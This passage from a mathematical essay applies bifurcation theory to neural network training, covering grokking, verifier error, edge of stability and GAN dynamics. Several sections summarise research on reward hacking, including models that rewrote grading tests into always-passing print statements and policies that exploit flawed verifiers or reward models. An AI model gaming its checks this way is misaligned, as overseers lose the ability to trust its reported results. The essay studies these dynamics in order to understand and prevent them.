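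The memorizing circuit needs larger weights to store each added training example, while the generalizing circuit doesn't have to change. Memorization therefore incurs a smaller penalty on large weights than generalization does when the dataset is very small, and a larger one when the dataset is large. At some critical dataset size, the two penalties are equal. Changing the penalty's strength multiplies both by the same factor, so it shouldn't affect the critical size.

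Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two behaviors that they believed nobody had reported. If a network has already grokked and training continues on a dataset well below the critical size, it should go back to memorizing and stop generalizing, which they call *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, a network should improve late in training but only partway, which they call *semi-grokking*. They found both in experiments, and one semi-grokking network ended at a test accuracy of 83%. These confirmed predictions support the theory more strongly than fitting an explanation to known curves would. Ungrokking also shows that reducing the dataset size can reverse the shift to generalization.

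It is less clear that a bifurcation occurs at the critical size. In a toy version of the theory, the two circuits have adjustable strengths w_G (generalizing) and w_M (memorizing), and only their sum matters for fitting the training examples. If the squared sizes of their weights add up, the penalty is proportional to

P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ),

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs at full strength, and κ plays the role of the number of layers. What happens when P_M grows past P_G depends on κ.

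- If κ is below 2, a mixture is cheapest, and its proportions change smoothly. For example, let κ = 1.5 and let P_M² grow in proportion to the number of examples. The generalizing circuit then supplies 11% of the total at half the critical size, 50% at the critical size and 89% at twice that size. There is one stable state throughout, so there is no bifurcation.
- If κ is above 2, mixtures are expensive, and each circuit on its own is stable on both sides of the critical size. Only the preference between them changes.
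- If κ is exactly 2, the two solutions exchange stability at the critical size, which is a bifurcation.

The experiments fit the mixture best. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, and a network would not readily ungrok if its generalizing solution stayed stable on small datasets. To test for hysteresis, researchers could train new networks and already grokked ones on the same dataset near the critical size. If a mixture is the only stable state, both groups should end at the same test accuracy.

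### Verifier error

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming often relies on a *verifier*, a program that checks each answer and rewards those that pass. Verifiers make mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

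A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so wrong answers have a reward advantage of −J. The equation for the spread of a shortcut under plain gradient ascent then applies with r = −J:

p′ = −Jp²(1 − p)²,

where p is now the share of wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding equation for GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which alters the speed but not the direction. When J is positive, p = 0 is stable and p = 1 is unstable. When J is negative, they swap. At J = 0, where wrong answers pass as often as right ones, training has no average direction at all.

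This is the bifurcation at r = 0 from the shortcut equation, with J as the control parameter. Both states exist on both sides of the threshold and no new one appears, so this is neither a soft nor a hard onset. Progress also slows as J approaches zero from above, much as the bridge takes longer to come to rest when the crowd is near its critical size.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the verifier's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

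| J | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that fail | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row, but the speed doesn't. If we apply the GRPO equation to the average accuracy, falling from 12.8% to 0.16% at J = −0.1 should take over a thousand times as long as rising to 16% at J = 0.3, but both changes happened within the same 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suggest part of the reason. A deteriorating model may write longer answers, and the software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, even if they were heading toward a correct result. This would push the real J below its nominal value. The experiment supports a reversal somewhere near J = 0, but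 something besides J drove the collapse.

The threshold also depends on the training recipe. These runs had no *KL penalty*, which many recipes use to keep the model's behavior close to that of a reference model. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times this penalty, the best share of wrong answers satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) − J/β,

where p_ref is the share in the reference model. There is exactly one solution for each J, and it moves smoothly through J = 0, so the bifurcation is gone. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO. The change can still be steep. With p_ref = 10% and β = 0.05, moving J from 0.1 to −0.1 raises the share of wrong answers from 1.5% to 45%. With β = 0.01, the same move raises it from almost nothing to 99.96%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a threshold.

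Real verifiers make systematic mistakes, unlike the random ones in this experiment. A test suite that omits an edge case passes every program that fails only on that case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of naturally weak test suites, found no growth in wrongly accepted answers in any of three model families, as the theory predicts when J is positive. The theory also predicts that these answers should disappear, but their share declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two. Every suite had a positive J, so the study couldn't test the threshold at zero. It also found that close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, so a suite with a good average J can still have a bad J on some tasks.

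Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why an error rate alone is not enough. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and certain wrong ones, which they call hacks, and rejects the rest. J is then never negative, yet training can still make the model less correct.

The outcome depends on how the answers share weights. For each group of answers, one direction in weight space raises the group's log-probability fastest. Moya, Thornley and Lin write these directions as s_G for correct answers, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected answers. If q is the share of hacks among accepted answers, q grows when

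(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. The second term grows with q because hacks contribute more to the training signal when they are more common.

In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one wrong answer that the verifier rejects, each with its own adjustable logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hack becomes more likely relative to the correct answer once it makes up more than half of what the verifier accepts. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, the hack 60% and the rejected answer 10%. The verifier passes all correct answers and 86% of wrong ones, so J is 0.14, and the equation for random errors predicts improvement. But gradient ascent on the verifier's reward makes the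 correct answer rarer and the hack more common.

In this example J is no longer a control parameter, because the false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers the model gives and so changes as the model learns. The value q = 1/2 is a threshold in the state, like the unstable amplitude that separates small disturbances from large ones on the bridge. An engineer can instead hold the verifier fixed, meaning the list of wrong answers it accepts. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record whether hacks exist, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Estimating J therefore requires someone to check answers independently.

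### The supply of legitimate reward

A model may also turn to cheating because honest work earns too little reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded them. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. After about 10 steps they went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25 they returned to cheating, now replacing the tests with print statements that always passed.

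Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because they solved too few problems honestly. To test this, they capped the number of correct attempts that could contribute to each training update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, the lower the cap, the earlier successful cheating took over.

The cap is a real control parameter, since the experimenters set it and hold it fixed. However, we would expect any increase in the relative advantage of cheating to cause an earlier onset, with or without a threshold. Finding a threshold would require testing caps on both sides of it. The closest case is Phi-4-mini-instruct, which returned to cheating on an easier set of problems with a cap but never without one. A threshold may lie between those conditions, or cheating may have been growing slowly in the uncapped run and would have taken over later. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct returned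 to cheating even without a cap.

The onset times could help settle this. Under the natural policy gradient, the time cheating takes to reach a given share is inversely proportional to its reward advantage. In an invented example, cheating takes over at steps 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 as the cap rises from 10 to 50. The reciprocals of these times fall in a straight line that would reach zero at a cap of 60, the predicted threshold. If the reciprocals leveled off above zero instead, the cap would affect only the timing. In the real runs, the models also changed how they cheated, so a single growth rate may not describe the whole process.

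### Stronger optimization after training

Developers can optimize a model's answers without changing its weights. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. The score is only a proxy for quality, so a larger n also gives the program more chances to pick an answer that scores well without being good. True quality often rises with n at first and then falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold. They prove that, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, average true quality either moves in one direction or has exactly one peak or trough.

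Such a peak is a turning point, not a bifurcation. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answers that score up to 0.95 are exactly as good as their scores, but those above 0.95 are worthless exploits. The average quality of the selected answer is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

This is 0.45 for n = 1, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4 and falls to 0.32 for n = 20, while the chance of selecting an exploit rises steadily from 5% to 19% to 64%. No state recovers from disturbances on one side of n = 4 but not on the other, and a developer who goes back to n = 4 gets the old behavior back at once.

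The peak's location also depends on how we value the answers. If exploits are worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the peak moves to n = 7, even though the model and the selection program behave the same. By contrast, the Millennium Bridge's threshold for swaying would not move if people cared less about the swaying. Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose a good value of n, which is useful in practice and doesn't require a bifurcation.

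### Model scale

Model size is the weakest candidate for a smooth control parameter, although plots of claimed emergent abilities usually have it on the horizontal axis. Essex and colleagues require a single parameter that changes continuously while the experimenter follows a state and its stability. Model size fails this requirement mainly because no state continues from one size to the next. The weights of a 1-billion-weight model and a 7-billion-weight model are points in different spaces, so a researcher cannot raise the size until the old state loses stability, or lower it again to look for hysteresis. Size also changes only in whole numbers of weights, but that by itself would matter little in a network with billions of them.

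Developers also tend to change other things along with size, such as the amount of data, the learning rate and the shape of the network. A sudden improvement between two models could come from any of these, from the metric or from a longer effective training run. Size can still affect where a threshold lies. To test this, a researcher could train models of several sizes, vary the verifier's false-positive rate within each size, and compare the values at which learning reverses. The false-positive rate would then be the control parameter, and size would be fixed within each sweep.

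## Optimization pressure as an energy source, and the effect of discrete steps

The Millennium Bridge's sway depended on both a control parameter and a continuing supply of energy from the walkers. The nearest equivalent to that energy supply in training is the gradient, which pushes the weights toward lower loss or higher reward. Unlike the walkers' push, the gradient weakens as training succeeds.

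### Walkers and gradients

In gradient flow, which idealizes training as continuous downhill motion on a fixed loss L, the weights θ obey θ′ = −∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient. By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

L′ = −‖∇L‖².

The squared gradient, added up over a whole run, therefore can't exceed the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. If a run starts at a loss of 2 and the loss can't go below 0, the total is at most 2, however long the run lasts. The energy the walkers supplied had no such limit, because the swaying deck came back to the same position about once a second and they added energy to it every time.

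Reinforcement learning can supply steadier pressure. As a model masters the easy problems, it starts to get a mix of right and wrong answers on harder ones, and the differences in reward provide a new training signal. GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, so the pressure stays large even when the differences are small. *JustRL* (2025) describes a run in which the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose smoothly from about −0.6 to 0.4 over 4,000 steps.

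The optimization pressure disappears when all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward, because no answer counts as better than the others. If a model solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts all have the same outcome with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99. It is also 92% at p = 0.01, so the pressure disappears as often on problems the model almost never solves as on those it almost always solves.

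*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* trained on human preferences scores the answers. Raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, even for a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly.

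Even steady optimization pressure is limited. Although the model generates its own training data, its average reward is a fixed function of its weights if the problems and the reward rule stay the same. Training increases this average reward, much as supervised training reduces a loss, until the reward reaches the highest level the model can achieve.

### Penalties as damping

Weight decay and the KL penalty both look like damping. If weight decay adds γ/2 times the squared norm of the weights θ to the loss, it pulls them toward zero with a force of −γθ. In gradient flow, this shrinks a small disturbance by an extra factor of e^(−γt).

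However, a damper on a bridge resists only the deck's motion, whatever the deck's position. Weight decay pulls even on weights that aren't moving, so it acts more like a spring, and it changes where training ends as well as how fast disturbances fade. This difference helps explain why a KL penalty removed the bifurcation in the verifier example, whereas the dampers on the bridge only raised the critical number of walkers.

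A KL penalty against a recent copy of the model is closer to friction. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that practical algorithms can measure drift from the previous iteration instead of from a fixed starting model. This penalty vanishes when the model stops changing, so it slows training without changing where training can settle.

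Some evidence suggests that penalties help in practice, but it doesn't isolate their effect. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a combination of techniques, including a KL penalty and reshaping of extreme rewards, extended stable RLHF training from 350 to 950 steps. With a larger reward model, training was stable without these techniques.

### Why gradient flow cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation

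Near a resting point, a small disturbance δ of the weights obeys δ′ = −Hδ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a smooth loss, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so H is symmetric.

The eigenvalues of a real symmetric matrix H are real. Suppose Hv = λv, where the eigenvector v and the eigenvalue λ may be complex, and let v* be the conjugate transpose of v. Then v*Hv = λv*v. The number v*Hv equals its own complex conjugate because H is real and symmetric, so it is real. Since v*v is real and positive, λ must be real.

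At a Hopf bifurcation, the linearized system has a pair of eigenvalues ±iω, with ω nonzero, which produce an oscillation that neither grows nor fades. Linearized gradient flow has only real eigenvalues, so it cannot have such a pair, whatever the values of its control parameters.

This means an oscillation can't emerge at a resting point. Cycles are also impossible everywhere else. A cycle would return the weights, and therefore the loss, to their starting values, but the loss falls whenever the gradient isn't zero and never rises.

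Gradient flow can still undergo bifurcations in which a real eigenvalue passes through zero. These include saddle-node, pitchfork and *transcritical* bifurcations. In a transcritical bifurcation, two resting points meet and exchange stability. Bifurcations of this kind can produce jumps and hysteresis. The proof excludes only the bridge's kind of instability, so it does not show that training on a fixed loss will change gradually.

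The proof also holds under some common changes to the training rule. The natural policy gradient multiplies the slope by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. F⁻¹H is generally not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix F^(−1/2)HF^(−1/2), so its eigenvalues are still real. *Momentum*, which carries over part of each weight change to the next step, makes the weights behave like a rolling ball with friction c. Along a direction of curvature h, the eigenvalues s satisfy s² + cs + h = 0. They can be complex, so the weights may oscillate, but they are purely imaginary only if c = 0.

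However, the proof applies only to the weights. The activity inside a recurrent network does not have to follow the slope of any function, so it can undergo a Hopf bifurcation as the weights change.

### Two learners with different objectives

The symmetry disappears when two sets of weights have different objectives. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator produces imitations of real data, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart. The generator lowers the same score that the discriminator raises. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) points out that, unlike the matrix for ordinary gradient ascent, the matrix for the joint system is not symmetric and can have complex eigenvalues.

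The simplest example has two numbers, with x lowering f = xy while y raises it. To add damping of strength α, let

f = xy + αx²/2 − αy²/2.

The equations are x′ = −αx − y and y′ = x − αy, with eigenvalues −α ± i. The distance r from the resting point at x = y = 0 follows r′ = −αr, so the pair spirals inward when α is positive, circles forever when α = 0, and spirals outward when α is negative. The complex eigenvalues cross the imaginary axis at α = 0, as a Hopf bifurcation requires.

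This linear system can't settle into a cycle of a definite size. For that, the objective needs higher-order terms. If we write μ for −α and add (x⁴ − y⁴)/4 to f, the average growth over a small, nearly circular orbit is approximately

r′ = μr − (3/4)r³.

A stable cycle now appears as μ passes zero, and its radius grows from zero as √(4μ/3), reaching about 0.2 at μ = 0.03. This is a Hopf bifurcation with soft onset, in which a negative damping coefficient plays the role of the walkers.

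Training in discrete steps supplies energy by itself. Each step moves the pair in a straight line off the circle, so the pair ends up slightly farther from the center. With a learning rate η and both numbers updated at once, each step multiplies the distance from the center by √((1 − ηα)² + η²).

| Damping α | Change in distance over 0.2 units of time, continuous | Change in distance per step, η = 0.2 |
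|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.0% |
| 0.05 | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| 0.1 | −2.0% | +0.02% |
| 0.2 | −3.9% | −1.9% |

The threshold moves from α = 0 to about α = 0.101, roughly η/2. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that, without damping, simultaneous updates in a minimal GAN move outward at any positive learning rate.

In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of transition in a GAN whose generator and discriminator each had one trainable number. With a learning rate of 0.2, training failed to settle when the penalty coefficient was 0.25 or less and converged when it was 0.325 or more. They located the threshold near 0.269 and showed from the higher derivatives that the onset is soft. In a GAN with very simple generator and discriminator models, trained on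 50,000 small images, the cycle shrank to a point at a penalty coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6.

They also constructed a polynomial example with hard onset, whose control parameter is the strength of the coupling between x and y. Below the threshold, the resting point attracts only nearby starting points. Their approximation gave a threshold of about 143, compared with about 135 in simulations. With infinitely small steps, the resting point would be stable at any coupling strength, so all the energy for the instability comes from the step size.

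For the same reason, the proof does not cover *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Each change in the program also changes its opponent, so there is no fixed loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its current copy moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. Self-play doesn't have to cycle like this, though. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) analyzes a game whose state is a single probability p. A single number cannot go around in a circle, but p starts to alternate between two values when the step size exceeds 2/(G₁p(1 − p)). In this formula, p is the resting value and G₁ measures how steeply the payoff difference between the two actions changes with p.

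A reward model retrained alongside the policy (the model being trained to answer) is a more realistic case. Let u be how much the policy exploits some flaw in the reward model, and let v be the size of the flaw. Near a resting point, a rough model is

u′ = −αu + bv and v′ = cu − αv,

with eigenvalues −α ± √(bc). A larger flaw makes exploitation more profitable, so b is positive. If retraining corrects the flaws that the policy exploits, c is negative and the eigenvalues are complex, which allows oscillation. If retraining makes the flaw worse, c is positive and the eigenvalues are real, so exploitation either fades or runs away without oscillating.

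Experiments provide examples that fit both signs of c, though neither example is a sustained oscillation. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy began to exploit a fixed reward model around step 120. Its training rewards jumped to nearly 1, while its accuracy on a math test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the experimenters updated the reward model along with the policy, accuracy rose steadily. Gauthier and colleagues describe the opposite case, which they call *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits gaps in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors.

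Gauthier and colleagues trace the collapse to a missing term in the policy update. Suppose the reward model settles before each policy update, so that its weights are a function φ*(θ) of the policy's weights θ. The policy's objective, J(θ, φ*(θ)), is then a fixed function of θ. Standard RLHF omits the part of this function's gradient that comes from the policy's influence on φ*. Without it, the update may not be the gradient of any function, and the proof no longer applies. With the exact term restored, training would again follow the gradient of a fixed function and could not undergo a Hopf bifurcation. Gauthier and colleagues restored an approximation of the term and prevented the collapse in a language model with about a billion weights.

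Some methods let a model reward itself. *Co-RL* (2026) reports that one such method, which rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, collapsed late in training because it increasingly reinforced wrong majorities. Two others gradually lost the variation in reward that drives learning. When two different models supplied each other's rewards, training stayed stable, and the final score on a math test was about 22 percentage points higher than with the majority method.

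### The flip bifurcation

Discrete steps can destabilize even ordinary training on a fixed loss. Consider the quadratic loss L = ax²/2, whose curvature a is also its sharpness. A step of gradient descent gives

x_(t+1) = x_t − ηax_t = (1 − ηa)x_t.

The error therefore shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1. With η = 0.01, a sharpness of 150 multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it on the other side. At a sharpness of 201 the multiplier is −1.01, so each overshoot is 1% larger than the last. The resting point loses stability when the multiplier passes −1, which is characteristic of a flip bifurcation. For gradient descent this happens at a sharpness of 2/η, here 200.

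Momentum raises the threshold. If each step also carries over a fraction β of the previous change, then

x_(t+1) = x_t − ηax_t + β(x_t − x_(t−1)).

At the threshold, x changes sign at every step but keeps the same size, so x_(t+1) and x_(t−1) both equal −x_t. This gives ηa = 2 + 2β, or a sharpness of 380 for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) derives both limits.

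On a quadratic loss, the oscillation grows without bound beyond the threshold. On other losses, the shape of the valley determines what happens. Suppose the loss is ax²/2 − bx⁴/4 near its minimum, with b positive, so the valley becomes less curved farther from the bottom. An alternation between x and −x then satisfies

x² = (ηa − 2)/(ηb).

The alternation exists only above the threshold and grows from zero, so the onset is soft. With a = b = 200 and η 1% above its critical value, x alternates between about 0.1 and −0.1. Reversing the sign of b makes the valley more curved. The alternation then exists only below the threshold, where it is unstable, and the onset is hard.

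For larger steps, the alternation can become unstable too. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) follows this sequence in a simplified model of networks of different depths. The first flip occurs at the same rescaled learning rate at every depth. At higher rates, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and the motion eventually becomes chaotic.

### How networks reach the edge

Real networks tend to reach this threshold without being tuned to do so. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers by gradient descent on all the training examples at once and tracked the sharpness. It usually rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they named the *edge of stability*. In a small network with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction when the sharpness passed 2/η, or 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then continued to fall unevenly.

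In another run, the experimenters lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the network had reached the edge. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit. This is strong evidence that 2/η is a real threshold, since changing η moved the plateau to the predicted place. The learning rate is clearly a control parameter, because the experimenters set it from outside. Sharpness depends on the weights, but it changes slowly compared with an oscillation that reverses at every step, so for that oscillation it acts as a slowly increasing control parameter.

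The oscillation also lowers the sharpness. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, summarize the mechanism, which Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed in 2023. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. The displacement adds Sx²/2 to the loss, so downhill steps reduce S, and they reduce it more when x is larger. If y is the amount by which S exceeds 2/η, a simplified version is

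x_(t+1) = −(1 + ηy_t)x_t and y_(t+1) = y_t + η(A − Bx_t²/2),

where A is the rate at which the rest of the loss raises the sharpness and B is the squared size of the sharpness gradient. When y is positive, x grows until it pushes y back down. The two effects balance at y = 0 and x² = 2A/B. Since A comes from the gradient of the loss, the oscillation weakens as that gradient fades. The edge of stability therefore has an energy source only while there is still something to learn.

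Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, connects this behavior to the flip bifurcation in networks with a continuous set of minima, which forms the floor of a valley. The weights alternate between the valley's two sides while drifting along the floor toward lower sharpness. If the onset is soft and the drift isn't zero, gradient descent that starts near a minimum with a sharpness of exactly 2/η converges to some point on the floor. The proof assumes a single sharpest direction. Gan leaves open why real networks seem to have the soft type of onset and why their sharpness rises in the first place. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) narrows the second question by finding that sharpness rises only if the sharpness at which the network would stabilize is above the initial sharpness.

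Here weight decay can act as real damping, though not always. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, add it to the equations above and find that swings in sharpness around 2/η fade exponentially. They saw this in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. In fully connected networks with strong weight decay (η = 0.02 and γ = 0.02), the sharpness leveled off at about 80 instead of the expected 2/η − γ = 99.98, and the loss still rose and fell as it does at the edge of stability.

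Their explanation is that weight decay pulls on the whole weight vector, which in these networks also lowers the sharpness. If this pull outweighs the forces that raise the sharpness, the balance at the edge of stability no longer exists. Here again, weight decay acts as a spring rather than a damper. A sharpness well below 2/η therefore doesn't prove that training is stable.

Loss spikes are not a reliable sign of a crossed threshold either. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) shows that, even below the threshold, a disturbance can grow before it fades when training uses momentum or Adam, a method that scales each weight's step separately. Ghosh treats the link between this growth and real loss spikes as a hypothesis, and tested it only in a network with 241 weights.

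### Effects on behavior

Kwag and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this instability affects what a network learns. They trained small networks to tell cars from trucks and split each run into two copies when it reached the edge. They kept the learning rate the same in one copy and halved it in the other, which put that copy below its new threshold. They compared the copies at equal values of η × steps to correct for the slower pace of the copy with the halved rate.

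The copies at the edge progressed faster on unusual and mislabeled images, and slower on typical and ambiguous ones. When Kwag and colleagues displaced the unusual images in random directions instead of a shared one, most of the advantage disappeared. This supports their explanation that the edge favors groups of examples whose gradients line up with the sharpest direction. They also found differences in robustness to deliberately altered images, but only in a single run of each setting.

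These changes concern the order in which a classifier learns examples, and none of this work connects the edge of stability to reward hacking or emergent misalignment. The flip is an unlikely explanation for either behavior because it makes weights alternate from one step to the next, while both behaviors persist over many steps. The slow drift along the valley floor is a more plausible explanation, but it is harder to study in language models because they usually train on random batches, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value under such training.

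The same split could test the idea on reward hacking. Researchers could copy a run before hacking begins and halve the learning rate in one copy. If hacking grows logistically at a fixed reward advantage, the slower copy should take twice as many steps to start hacking, so both copies should start at the same value of η × steps. If hacking depends on the discrete-step instability, the slower copy should start at a higher value of η × steps, or not at all.

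## Whether a few dominant modes govern a network with billions of weights

One equation in r was enough to describe the swaying of the Millennium Bridge. At the edge of stability, a network starts to oscillate along its sharpest direction, even if it has many thousands of others. Whether other abrupt changes in training involve so few directions depends on how quickly the network recovers from disturbances in the remaining ones.

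### The center manifold theorem

Near a resting point, each direction of motion has an eigenvalue whose real part is its growth rate. If a few growth rates are zero at the threshold and all the others are negative, then by the center manifold theorem a curved surface passes through the resting point, with one dimension for each zero growth rate. Nearby paths approach this surface exponentially fast, so the motion along it determines whether the resting point is stable and which new states appear close by. To cover both sides of the threshold, mathematicians treat the control parameter as an extra variable that never changes.

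A system with two variables shows how this works:

x′ = μx + xy and y′ = −λy − x².

With λ = 1 and μ close to zero, y settles near −x² long before x changes much. Substituting this into the equation for x gives x′ = μx − x³, the soft-onset equation. The fast variable's response to x produces the cubic term that stops the growth. If the second equation had +x² instead of −x², the cubic term would speed up the growth and the onset would be hard. A thousand more fast variables like y would each change the coefficient of x³, but x would still need only one equation, so high dimension is not a problem if the other directions recover quickly.

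If the damped modes recover slowly, the single equation is accurate only very close to the threshold. Suppose μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, so that y takes ten times as long to settle as x takes to grow. The single equation predicts a steady rise to x = √(λμ), or about 0.003. In the full system, x overshoots to about 0.01, then settles to 0.003 through fading oscillations, which no single equation of this kind can produce. The oscillations disappear only when μ is below λ/8, here 0.000125.

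### Flat directions in trained networks

In gradient flow, the growth rate along a direction is the negative of the loss's curvature in that direction, so a direction with no curvature has a growth rate of zero whether or not the system is near a threshold. Trained networks have many such flat directions, partly because of symmetry. For example, if a hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs and is linear for positive ones, doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Each such unit contributes at least one flat direction.

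Excess weights add even more flat directions. Suppose a network with a million weights fits 10,000 target numbers exactly. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian at that point is a sum of 10,000 terms, each with curvature in only one direction. At least 990,000 directions are therefore flat, and the center manifold has at least that many dimensions. The theorem still holds but no longer simplifies the problem.

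Motion along the flat directions can change the stability of the sharp ones, so we can't simply ignore it. Consider a network with one input weight a, one output weight b and loss (1 − ab)²/2. Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 225 at a = 15. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 200, so it is stable at the first minimum and unstable at the second. The instability comes from moving along the curve of minima, which an analysis of only the sharp direction would leave out.

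Weight decay helps justify a reduction to a few modes, because it adds γ to the curvature in every direction. With γ = 0.01, disturbances along formerly flat directions fade over about 100 units of time. The reduction could then work for instabilities that develop much more slowly than that.

### The center-manifold reduction of learning

Hazelden and Shea-Brown avoid the flat directions among the weights by treating the activity of a recurrent network as the state. They study how a bifurcation in that activity affects learning. The effect depends on what they call the parameter-to-state Jacobian, a large matrix with one column for each weight and one row for each neuron at each time step in each sample run. Each entry measures how much a tiny change in the column's weight would change the row's activity. Gradient descent calculates its weight changes by passing errors in the activity back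 through this matrix, so we can call it the learning operator.

Near a bifurcation, a single combination of the weights, μ, controls the stability of the activity. The learning operator is then approximately a product,

(response of the activity to μ) × (response of μ to each weight).

Such a matrix has rank one because all its rows are multiples of one another. The weights also affect the activity in other ways, but near the threshold the response to μ becomes much larger than the rest. For example, if the activity α follows α_(t+1) = (1 + μ)α_t, its sensitivity to μ after t steps is t(1 + μ)^(t−1) times the starting activity. At μ = −0.1 this factor never exceeds 3.9, because old disturbances fade. At μ = 0 it reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps growing. The amplification therefore comes from critical slowing down. An oscillation needs two coordinates, so its operator has rank two.

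To test this, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built recurrent networks of 32 neurons with 1,056 weights and biases. In each network they mixed a critical mode into a set of random stable modes, located the bifurcation, and measured the full operator at 14 distances from it. The table gives the averages over five random seeds at the closest distance. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the operator's effect, and they calculated it from the operator multiplied by its transpose.

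| Bifurcation in the activity | Effective rank | Error in the predicted operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker (a Hopf bifurcation in discrete steps) | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The operator was predicted from the critical directions and the reduced equation, without being fitted to the measurements, so the result is strong evidence for the mathematics. But the networks were built with a separation between critical and stable modes, so the test can't show whether ordinary training produces one.

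A trained network gave more mixed results. It had two tasks: from some starting positions its activity had to settle at one of two points, and from others it had to circle. Near step 8,800, the loss on the first task dropped abruptly while the loss on the second rose. Rank one would explain this, because all errors would then pass through the same direction, and a task would get worse if its error pointed the opposite way from the total. The theory correctly predicted whether each loss would rise or fall in most of the main events. But when Hazelden and Shea-Brown rescaled the gradient along only the leading direction, large swings in the loss remained. Rescaling three directions removed them, which suggests that one mode was not enough to explain them even in this small network.

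The evidence from a larger network, trained on 15 tasks, is weaker. They kept its weights fixed and gradually changed an input that tells the network whether to remember something or respond. The size of the learning operator peaked at input values that depended on the task. For one memory task, they also located the resting points and found that their stability changed over the same range of inputs. They did not check this for the other 14 tasks, and they warn that such a peak, or a fall in rank, can occur without a bifurcation.

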